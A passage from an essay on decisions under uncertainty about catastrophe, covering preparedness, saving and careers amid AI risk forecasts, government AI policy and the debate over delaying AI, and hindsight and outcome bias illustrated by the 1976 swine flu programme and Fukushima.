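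His other main suggestion is better computer security, including unique passwords, backups and an agreement with relatives never to send money in response to an urgent message without checking through another channel. These steps would help even if no catastrophe came, because fraud is already common. The household's tinned food, by contrast, has only a cost in the "no catastrophe" column.

Norman would spend perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on these preparations, then go back to helping prevent the disasters. People with more space and money might store enough for a month or two, but he finds the extra benefit less clear. He gives no figures for the risk, so the total is a matter of judgement, but it seems easy to justify. If £300 of preparations would spare a household a harm it values at £30,000, they are worth buying if the chance of such a disaster is above 1%.

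Larger decisions, such as whether to save for old age, are harder. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, would very likely destroy everything of value if someone built it reasonably soon. Yet he advises readers who agree with him to keep living fairly normal lives. He argues that a normal future could still happen, and that being unprepared for one will frighten people and strain their relationships with family and colleagues. He also doubts that people would gain much by abandoning the future. Living as though there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month, but he expects it to feel empty after that, and even the gloomiest forecasts he had seen left enough years for people to face the consequences.

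Mowshowitz recommends saving most, but not all, of what one would otherwise have saved for retirement. A simple model shows why a pessimistic forecast might reduce saving without ending it. Suppose someone divides 100 between the present and old age, earns no interest, and benefits as much from doubling a small budget as from doubling a large one. If *s* is the chance that the savings will be useful, the best amount to save is 100 × *s*/(1 + *s*).

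| Chance that savings will be useful | Amount to save |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 50 |
| 80% | 44 |
| 50% | 33 |
| 10% | 9 |

Even someone who sees only a 10% chance that retirement savings will be useful should therefore save something, because old age with no money would be so bad. A state pension or a well-off family would weaken this conclusion, since the saver would have something else to live on.

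It is also unclear what savings would be worth if AI went *well*. AI might make everything so cheap that an extra thousand pounds would hardly matter, which would be a reason to spend more now. But investments might also grow enormously, and Mowshowitz thinks that starting with capital would be very important in some transformed worlds. A hopeful forecast therefore doesn't clearly favour either spending or saving.

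Saving in a retirement account is easier to reverse than it looks. Mowshowitz says that an American can empty one in about a week, for a penalty of 10% plus the tax due, and that within a few years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. A saver can put money away now and write down what would prompt a withdrawal. Someone who doesn't save can't make up the missed years of saving as cheaply.

Mowshowitz also repeats the story that employees of RAND, who planned for nuclear war, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to need them. He calls the story famous but gives no source, and it may be only a legend. Someone who joined RAND at 30 in 1955 would have turned 65 in 1990 and could have used the money. Mowshowitz thinks the employees' attitude was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster, but he believes the risk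 of nuclear war should not radically change how people live unless they can do something about it.

He advises even more strongly against running up debts in the hope of never having to repay them, though he makes an exception for mortgages. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 has to decide what to do if the world is still there when the loan comes due. If they intend to repay, they must start preparing now, so the loan doesn't give them much more to spend. If they don't, they are betting their finances that a catastrophe will not only happen but happen before the money is due. Borrowing would make sense only for someone who was very confident about the timing and had a very good use for the money.

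The decision whether to have children is hard to fit into a plan of small, reversible steps, because having them is irreversible and putting them off can become so. Mowshowitz thinks people who want children should have them even if the world might end, since he would rather exist for a while than never exist. Norman recommends a list of preparations by John-Clark Levin but disagrees most with its advice about children. Norman thinks having them is probably good despite the risk, but he wants to think about it more before having any himself.

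When asked for "no regrets" steps, comparable to storing tinned food, Mowshowitz suggested staying flexible and perhaps learning to code. He thought coding would help people keep up with events, and that if AI removed the demand for it, that would be the least of their worries. Engineers at some leading AI companies have since reported that AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems. Whether a step counts as "no regrets" depends on which futures people have considered. Learning to code may still be useful, but people can now easily imagine a future in which programmers lose their jobs and very little else goes wrong.

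### Regrets about careers

Changing careers is more like the desert retreat than the torches, because it takes years and is hard to undo. Some people have regretted ignoring the danger from AI, and others have regretted reorganising their lives around it.

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. He thought of its members mainly as people who paid for malaria nets and campaigned for caged hens, but most of them wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in *Vox* that he feared a technology that didn't exist was distracting them. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews says it is now extremely obvious that he was wrong. The people he met at the conference included Chris Olah, who went on to help found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who became responsible for the personality of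 Anthropic's AI system, Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

Matthews now works for the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which pays for a good deal of work on AI risk, so he is not a neutral judge of the people he praises. He admits he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously. But he does not think he should have adopted those people's views in 2015, and says they disagreed among themselves. Askell was then studying for a doctorate in philosophy and Shlegeris was writing software at PayPal. They first kept an open mind, which took little effort, and only later made the much larger commitment of working on AI safety full time.

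Matthews's account also shows how a trigger can fail. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would issue joint statements about it and insurers would prepare for a shock. He relied on respectable institutions to warn him, but they were worse at predicting the future than he had supposed, or less interested in trying. A trigger based on what AI systems could do would probably have gone off sooner than one based on what insurers were doing.

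Matthews now trusts the people who were worried in 2015 much more, though not completely. He would once have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth outright, and he is now extremely sceptical of it. That increase in trust seems about right for a single success, even a large one. The colleagues he remembers are the ones whose bets succeeded, and he notes that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, made speculative predictions that went badly wrong.

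In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj accepts that Matthews was mistaken but questions how much good the others did by being right. Two early effective altruists, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped invent the training method that turns a language model into a useful assistant. They meant it as a safety technique, but it proved essential for building the kind of AI they feared. Others in the movement worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training them. At OpenAI, by one journalist's account, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer for the next language model, while many of his colleagues doubted the idea would work.

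If that is correct, some of the people who prepared most seriously for the catastrophe also brought it closer. henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would have happened without them, and that it might have happened anyway. This also matters to Matthews's regret, because "go and work on AI" may not have been the best act for everyone who believed the warning. Mowshowitz thinks that people who enter the field to help usually end up mainly making AI more capable.

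Mowshowitz's example of regret in the other direction is Cate Hall, who had publicly admitted to overreacting to an earlier fear of AI. According to him, she readily accepted that her earlier position made little physical sense, and he believed that she and others had adopted it largely by copying the people around them. Another person reported dozens of similar cases. Mowshowitz defended Hall against people who mocked her, arguing that she was embarrassing herself to help others. Such admissions are probably rarer than the mistakes, since people who gave up a career for a disaster that never came have little to gain by saying so.

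The same thing could be happening again. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) described the industry's most apocalyptic people as increasingly panicked and harder to dismiss. Panic spreads whether or not the evidence has changed, so someone thinking of leaving a profession should be able to explain what they have learned about AI itself since they last considered leaving. Mowshowitz adds that a really bad reason to burn one's bridges is to satisfy people who ask why one hasn't. A person can think catastrophe is quite possible, say so loudly, and still be right to keep a job and a pension.

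### Building the power to act later

Governments face the same question of timing on a larger scale. If they regulate AI before they understand it, they may write bad rules and lose some of its benefits, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may act too late. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but immediately start building their ability to regulate well.

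They have a good reason to separate rules from expertise. Rules are hard to remove, and governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 the United States passed a law to control home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. But building a competent agency takes years, because the government has to recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways to test AI systems. Detailed rules are therefore like the rest of the household's supplies, which it can leave until there is a warning. Expertise is more like the respirator, because a government that waits until it needs expertise may not get it in time.

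Winter and Bullock recommend steps including requiring AI companies to report on their systems, protecting employees who disclose dangers, testing models before release and helping companies prevent theft of their models. They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions faster than legislatures can. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation.

Their claim about how *much* to spend is less convincing. They argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparations, because the stakes are at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Even a 5% chance of some positive effect, they say, would justify the cost a thousand times over.

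A programme with a 5% chance of success is worth funding only if success would bring a benefit more than twenty times the cost, and "some positive effect" could be much smaller than that. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, and a programme costing $10 billion has a 5% chance of working. If success would lower the risk of the catastrophe by one percentage point, the programme is worth $50 billion on average and the government should pay for it. If success would lower the risk of the same $100 trillion loss by only a hundredth of a point, the programme is worth $0.5 billion and the government should refuse. Winter and Bullock also want governments to spend political capital almost without limit, but a minister who uses it all on AI will have none left for preventing pandemics.

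A weaker argument can also justify large budgets. Shulman and Thornley maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think appeals to the distant future would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so no democratic government could follow them. Charles Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that people needn't believe in a 90% chance of disaster to act, and that even a 1% chance would justify measures large enough to matter to the economy.

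In October 2025 RAND published a report on what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, softening or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. This approach is useful when nobody knows the probability, because people who disagree about the risk can often agree on how high it would have to be for a measure to be worth paying for.

It is also uncertain how well the measures would work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes three rounds of questions put to 24 American experts in early 2025 about eleven kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts were not very optimistic that the measures were feasible. If a measure is only half as likely to work as its supporters think, the risk needed to justify it doubles.

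### Low-regret policies and their triggers

Some people who want governments to prepare for AI look for "low-regret" policies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined their case and made 23 recommendations. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* set out tests for such proposals. A policy should concentrate on activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should also be cheap, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.

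These are sensible tests, but "low-regret" has a narrower meaning here than in minimax regret, because it mainly covers the regret of having acted needlessly. The household's water and torches are low-regret because they waste only 0.1 if nothing happens. But in a reducible catastrophe, a household with nothing else would lose about 40, compared with 15 if it had the retreat. Its largest regret is therefore about 25, so a household using minimax regret would never stop at water and torches. A government can use a list of low-regret policies to decide where to start, but not to judge when it has done enough.

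Replying to a shorter version of the argument by Bullock (2026), a reader of AI Frontiers said the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers that preparation has built. Winter and Bullock say that their preparations would become mostly redundant if AI progress clearly stalled, and that real regulation might become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. In the many possible situations between these two, institutions could repeat the delay that caught out Matthews, each waiting for another to sound the alarm.

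A government could shorten the delay by fixing its triggers in advance. For example, it could require developers to report every large training run once independent testers find that an AI system can do most AI research without help. The company developing the system would have a strong reason to dispute the result, so the government would need to choose the testers and the test before anyone knew whose system would trigger the requirement. The employees who signed the July letter believe their companies are already close to fully automating their research. If they are right, there may be little time left to agree on the trigger.

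Pacing would also require other countries to take part, and each would want proof that the others were keeping their promises. IFP recommends that the United States use its official talks with China to prepare ways of checking. These also take a long time to prepare. Preparing them would not commit either country to slowing down, but neither could safely slow down without them.

### The regret of waiting too long for AI

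These proposals treat a slower pace as something governments may one day want, but some people think delay would be the greater mistake. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that advanced AI could speed up medicine and make billions of living people much richer, so each year without it forgoes very large benefits. He would gladly accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

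Barnett's two examples fall on either side of a threshold. With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average. If a ten-year delay results in a billion deaths, it has to lower the risk by about 12.5 points to be worthwhile, and a one-year delay by about 1.25 points. This assumes AI would start saving all those people immediately. If its medical benefits took twenty years to reach most patients, or if medicine improved quickly without it, a delay would result in fewer deaths and the threshold would fall.

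For the ten-year delay, the losses in lives look like this:

| | AI safe either way (99%) | AI fatal only without the delay (1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not delay | 0 | 8 billion |
| Delay ten years | 1 billion | 1 billion |

On average, going ahead would lose 80 million lives and delaying would lose a billion, so Barnett's conclusion follows from his figures. Minimax regret favours delaying, however unlikely the outcome in the right-hand column, because the largest regret is 7 billion lives for going ahead and 1 billion for delaying. Someone who supports a long pause because extinction would be the more regrettable mistake is relying on this comparison, and still has to show that a pause would reduce the risk enough.

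The table leaves out a state in which AI kills everyone no matter when it arrives. In that state, a ten-year delay would give most people alive today ten more years of life, so acting against an unpreventable catastrophe would be worth something, unlike in the household's case. The omission matters little if such a state is as unlikely as Barnett believes, but it matters a lot to someone who thinks it probable.

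Many supporters of caution would object that the table counts only people alive now. Barnett is answering Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which estimated that humanity could eventually have far more than 10²³ descendants. On that view, reducing the risk of extinction even slightly is worth more than any number of lives that faster progress could save. Barnett replies that an asteroid might leave the Earth without intelligent life, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, so the loss, though terrible, would fall on the people then alive. One of his readers answered that people also care what their successors are like, and would prefer, for instance, that those future beings were not being tortured. Barnett doubts that anyone can predict how a delay now would affect the very distant future.

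Barnett also doubts that a pause would make AI much safer. Cars, aeroplanes and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. A reader who agreed pointed out that it is harder to adapt when change is very fast, and asked how fast Barnett thought AI should advance. Another suggested speeding up specialised medical systems while slowing down general ones. Barnett expects general systems to do far more for health, because a medical invention needs whole industries behind it. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed large helium-liquefying plants that didn't exist yet. He thinks the usefulness of general AI can't be separated from its danger. Learning from mistakes is a good argument about dangers that people survive, but it doesn't apply to an accident that kills everyone.

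Barnett says he can't identify any historical case in which hindsight clearly vindicated a general principle of caution, and he doubts that humanity would have done better if Britain had industrialised much more slowly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because disasters that caution prevented are hard to find in the historical record. The harm from excessive caution can be just as hard to see. Winter and Bullock suggest that overregulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, but few of the victims' families could have known that building more reactors might have prevented those deaths.

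### Preparing to recover

Society can build resilience to AI-related harms without first settling how fast AI should develop. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects accidents, misuse and disruption to keep recurring, as they do in other complex technologies. He argues that countries and firms that handle these well could gain more from AI in the long run than ones that reach the most advanced systems first. If he is right, resilience is partly a way to get more out of AI, so it should appeal to people like Barnett who don't want to slow AI down.

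RAND has also run exercises in which participants imagine managing an AI crisis. In the exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted to be able to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, and they wanted more robust services such as power and water. They also wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on such plans for cases in which people lose control of an AI system.

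Stronger power and water systems are worth having anyway, because storms and ordinary hackers can also damage them. A plan for losing control of an AI is more specialised, but it costs little to write. It has to specify who can order a system shut down and on what evidence, since officials who argue about this during the emergency may run out of time to act.

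## Judging the decision afterwards

After a disaster, or an expensive precaution that proved unnecessary, somebody usually asks whether the decision was a good one. Voters, courts, commissions of inquiry and households looking back on their own choices all know the outcome, which the decider did not know when choosing. This knowledge can distort their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, so the reviewer gets the probabilities wrong. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decider knew at the time. A reviewer with this bias may have the probabilities right and still rate a decision lower because it ended badly.

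### Remembering the odds

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff asked students in Israel to read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students read only the passage. The others were split into four groups, and a final sentence told each group that a different outcome had occurred, which was false for three of the groups.

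English-speaking students who had only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurka victory from 21% to 38%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read about an outcome thought it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won attached much more importance to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp reverses.

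Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. When he asked students to guess how others who had not seen the outcome would answer, the gap was 8.7 points.

Fischhoff acknowledged that some of the first effect could be reasonable, since people can learn from outcomes. Someone who hears of another Gurka victory may have good reason to rate the Gurkas' chances more highly. But this doesn't justify the other two results, because those students were estimating what someone who didn't know the outcome would think, and knowing the outcome doesn't help with that.

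Even a small hindsight effect can make a household's sound decision look like a mistake. On its second estimate, the household put the reducible risk at 2% and sensibly bought nothing, because preparing was worthwhile only above 3.3%. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. Doubling the odds would turn 2% into nearly 4%, so after a catastrophe the household would remember a risk high enough to justify preparing. This is only a rough guide, because the outcomes in the experiments started at between 6% and 44%, and the effect was stronger for the less likely ones. Fischhoff wrote that people who are caught unprepared and misremember in this way add "the insult of regret" to the injury of the event itself. A dated note of the original 2% estimate would spare the household that regret.

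Later attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Pooling all its comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one more failure, from 2024, but that study also looked at symptoms of depression and reported its result in almost the same words as the 2025 study, so the two may not be independent.

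The size of the bias in short written cases is therefore uncertain, but the wider evidence for the bias is stronger. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found it in many experiments and real settings, and that researchers in other disciplines have linked it to problems with court judgments, patents and safety engineering. The bias may also take different forms. *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* found that it differed depending on whether people were recalling their own predictions, judging how foreseeable the events had been, or judging how inevitable they were.

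### Marking a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988) studied outcome bias separately in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling people the probabilities. One of their cases was a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. On these figures, the man could expect 10 more years without the operation and 13.8 with it (92% of 15), so the decision looks reasonable.

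Twenty students rated the thinking behind the decision to operate on a scale from −3, for an inexcusable mistake, to 3, for a clearly correct choice. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had repeated their first answer from memory, which probably made the gap smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people online only one version of a medical case. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. The effects are large, at 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, but they come from a single case.

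Believing that outcomes are irrelevant only partly protects people from being influenced by them. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no, but those seven had still rated the successes higher. In the larger study, only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

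Most people in that study thought that outcomes *should* count, and in ordinary life this is often reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer who doesn't know what the decider knew can learn something from the result. Suppose half of all unprepared households had carefully and correctly estimated their risk at 2%, while the other half had ignored a risk of 20%. Of the households that then suffer a catastrophe, 10 in 11 will have ignored the higher risk, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about such a household is right to suspect carelessness. But if the reviewer can see from the household's notes that it carefully estimated its risk at 2%, the catastrophe is no longer a reason to think the household careless.

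People also judge decisions by what would have happened otherwise. In another of Baron and Hershey's cases, a man chose $200 for certain over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. He had $200 either way, so the students were rating him lower for his regret. A household that stores food on its first estimate will be open to the same criticism in 96 cases out of 100, although it had good reasons to store the food.

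Outcome bias can lead people to trust the worse decider. Baron and Hershey asked a class to imagine a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the mystery deck. In two versions of the story, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a losing card, which suggested that the mystery deck was the worse one, but not after a winning card. Yet when the student won both times, 13 class members became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

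A leader who neglects a danger but gets lucky may gain trust in the same way. Correcting people's memory of the odds wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that hindsight and outcome independently affect how people evaluate decisions.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976 a new influenza virus, related to one that infects pigs, spread among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the government's response for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977. In the chapter *Sencer Decides*, Walter Dowdle, a scientist at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recalls that in March officials could not say that the virus would spread further. But they knew that it had passed from person to person at Fort Dix, and that people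 under about 50 had no immunity to it.

A March 13 memo to the health secretary listed four options, from leaving the matter to the market to immunising almost the whole population. It supported a large federal programme with the argument that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This is the argument from regret, and as usual it leaves out how likely each mistake is. According to *Reflections*, another chapter of the report, officials refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. The chapter also includes a grid by the epidemiologist Reuel Stallones, much like Horn's, that sets programme or no programme against pandemic or no pandemic.

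Officials had a good reason to make part of the decision quickly. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, and the roosters needed to fertilise them were soon due for their annual slaughter. Without the roosters, production could not have resumed for several months.

The government went ahead, and more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine that autumn. No pandemic came. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis, and officials suspended the programme in December. Investigators counted 532 cases among people who had recently had the vaccine, 32 of them fatal. Some of these people would have fallen ill anyway, and the investigators put the added risk at about one case in 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases.

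Blaming officials for failing to predict this illness would be hindsight bias. In *Swine flu 'debacle' of 1976 is recalled*, David Sencer, the director of the CDC, told the Los Angeles Times that people had used flu vaccine for many years without such a problem. With later knowledge, he said, "we might have done things differently". But the memo described money as the only downside of an unnecessary programme, and a careful official could have questioned that at the time.

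Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised the CDC, thought that doctors should always be conservative about putting foreign material into the body, and especially into 200 million bodies. He didn't need to know about Guillain-Barré syndrome to think this. A side effect that affected one person in 100,000 might be too rare for anyone to have noticed, but it would still harm 2,000 people in a programme of that size.

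Alexander suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way, but he said so so mildly that colleagues could hardly remember it afterwards. His suggestion separated two decisions that had been joined in the memo. The government had to decide about production in March, because of the roosters, but it could have decided later whether to inject healthy people. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised officials for committing themselves too early to more than was necessary. They also thought that specialists had been too confident on thin evidence, and that nobody had planned for reconsidering the programme if the virus failed to return.

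Stockpiling was also risky, since a pandemic might have spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. An editorial in The Harvard Crimson in January 1977 argued that surveillance would have given almost instant warning, and that even a violent epidemic takes some weeks to spread. But immunising a whole country takes much longer than that.

Whether the programme was justified depends partly on how many lives would be lost by starting vaccination late. Suppose, for illustration, that vaccinating everyone in advance would cause 100 deaths from side effects, and that in a pandemic it would save 10,000 more lives than vaccinating from a stockpile. Vaccinating in advance would then be better if the chance of a pandemic were above 1%. If it would save only 1,000 more lives, the chance would have to be above 9%. Officials who thought the chance was at least 10% could therefore have defended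 the programme in either case, but those who put it at 2% could have defended it only in the first.

Making the vaccine was sound, but giving it to everyone in advance was debatable. The clearest fault is that the memo contained no proper comparison between vaccinating everyone in advance and stockpiling the vaccine, and no trigger for using a stockpile. If a pandemic had come that winter, the programme would probably now be famous for its foresight, but the memo would still have had this fault.

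### The tsunami at Fukushima

The disaster that officials prepared for in 1976 did not come. In Japan, TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, was unprepared for the tsunami that flooded the site on March 11, 2011. In 2002 a government panel had warned that a large earthquake and tsunami could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. In 2008 engineers applied this warning to the plant and calculated that a tsunami could reach about 15.7 metres, while the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Sakae Muto, a TEPCO executive, asked for an engineering society to study the question first. TEPCO had still built no defences against a wave of that size when the 2011 tsunami knocked out the power for cooling and three reactors melted down.

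TEPCO's 2008 estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres now looks like a prediction, because the water in 2011 rose to a similar height in parts of the site. At the time it was one calculation, based on an assessment that some experts doubted, and TEPCO also had an older, much lower estimate. A fair reviewer has to consider how uncertain the 15.7-metre figure seemed in 2008.

Japanese courts have considered whether TEPCO or the state could have foreseen such a tsunami, and whether the precautions they should have taken would have prevented the accident. These questions match two premises of the argument from regret.

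In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court decided by three votes to one that the state was not liable to people who had fled the area around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami estimated in 2008. The 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one in that estimate, and the tsunami came from a wider range of directions, so in the majority's view water would have flooded the plant anyway. The majority didn't decide whether the tsunami had been foreseeable.

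Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the 2002 assessment was a good enough reason to act, and he did not accept that a sea wall was the only measure to consider. TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight, which he thought would probably have prevented the disaster. In the household's terms, the majority classed the tsunami as unpreventable and Miura classed it as reducible, because they were considering different options.

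The majority's reasoning is a poor way to judge the decision, though it may be right for a lawsuit, where a court has to ask whether an omission caused the harm. As far as anyone could tell in 2008, a wall built for the estimated tsunami would have worked, so the fact that the real one in 2011 would probably have overwhelmed it does not justify the choice not to build it.

The criminal case depended mainly on whether the disaster was foreseeable. Court-appointed lawyers prosecuted three former executives over the deaths of 44 people, mostly patients evacuated from a hospital near the plant. A Tokyo court acquitted all three in 2019 because it did not think the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to require them to shut down the reactors until better defences were ready. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025. The third defendant, Tsunehisa Katsumata,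 had died the year before.

TEPCO's shareholders did better at first, when in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The court found the assessment credible and thought watertight buildings could probably have prevented the accident. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award because it did not think the executives had enough reason to foresee such a large tsunami.

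These rulings leave open a criticism that no court had to settle. The less a precaution costs, the less foreseeable a danger has to be to justify it. As an invented example, suppose an accident would cost 10 trillion yen, and shutting the plant until a wall was ready would cost 1 trillion. The shutdown would be justified only if the chance of a disastrous tsunami were above 10%. If watertight doors and batteries on higher ground cost 20 billion yen and would halve the loss, they would be worth having at any chance above 0.4%.

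Suppose an executive thought the 2002 assessment had a 25% chance of being right and that, if it was right, there was a 4% chance of such a tsunami in the plant's remaining life. The overall chance would be 1%, which is much too low to justify closing the plant but more than enough to justify the doors. So someone who doubted the assessment could still have had good reason to take cheap precautions, and waiting for more research was a weak reason to delay them.

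A society can settle who should compensate the victims of a decision without first proving that the decision was bad. Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant compensate victims of an accident whether or not it was at fault, and the American government paid millions of dollars to people harmed by the swine flu vaccine.

### Blame and regret

Expected blame can influence officials as much as expected regret. Neustadt and Fineberg report that some of those who favoured immediate vaccination in 1976 worried that, if the vaccine were stockpiled and people began to die, critics would say the government had made a vaccine that could save lives and then left it in the refrigerator. This fear differs from regret because it concerns what other people will notice and whom they will hold responsible.

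In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US federal disaster spending with each county's votes for the president's party. Voters rewarded the party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending saved about $15 in later damage.

Measured regret supports the opposite judgment. The president who neglected preparedness could have avoided a $15 million loss by spending $1 million, so the regret is $14 million. The relief payments don't reduce this regret, because they only move the loss from the victims to the taxpayers. They do reduce the blame, because voters see the cheques but not the damage that better preparation would have avoided.

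Later studies support the finding that voters reward relief. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood gained the governing Social Democrats about seven percentage points in the flooded areas that year, and that about a quarter of the gain remained at the next election in 2005. *Make It Rain?* (Gasper and Reeves, 2011) found that American voters punished politicians for damage from severe weather but reacted more strongly to how politicians responded. Voters rewarded governors who asked for federal help and punished presidents who refused it.

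Neither study directly tested preparedness spending, so Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters don't reward it has less support than the other half of their result. Voters may also have a sensible reason for withholding credit. Most can't tell a useful flood defence from a wasteful one until there is a flood, and a politician who expected easy votes for "preparedness" could spend the money on friends. But when voters punish a governor for a storm that nobody could have stopped, they assign blame even though the measured regret is zero.

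Expected blame can lead to too much preparation or too little, depending on what people can see. Everyone notices a blackout, so Britain's electricity system operator has a reason to be too cautious. A mayor has a reason to build too few flood defences, because she pays for them now and may be out of office before the flood. An official who says "we would never be forgiven" may be predicting the public's reaction accurately, but that doesn't show how much good the precaution would do.

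### A procedure for reviewers

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct earlier points of view might. Baron and Hershey likewise suggest analysing a bad result again from the decider's point of view at the time. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019), in *Trust the process not the product*, advises people who review cases to consider what staff knew when they made a decision, and to ask in detail how they reached it. A reviewer can do this by answering four questions in order:

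1. What did the decider know, or could have found out at a reasonable cost? The answer should come from dated documents where possible, and include evidence that pointed the other way.
2. Which options did the decider have? The list should include partial measures and waiting for a trigger, even if nobody proposed them at the time.
3. Which options would have helped, how much and at what cost, as far as anyone could tell then? The reviewer should put a rough range on the probability of the danger and compare it with the threshold for each option.
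4. Would the verdict be the same if the outcome had been different?

The first three questions reconstruct the decision table, and the last checks for outcome bias. In Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, decision-makers imagine such reviews in advance, so a household that used his method will already have written most of the answers.

Reviewers can answer the fourth question more rigorously than by asking themselves. An organisation can remove the outcome from the file before a group judges the decision. It can also give two groups the same file with opposite outcomes, as Aiyer and colleagues did with the heart operation, and see how far their verdicts differ. Neither method would work for Fukushima, because every reviewer knows what happened. In that case, it may help to have each reviewer write an account of how the other outcome could have come about before giving a probability.

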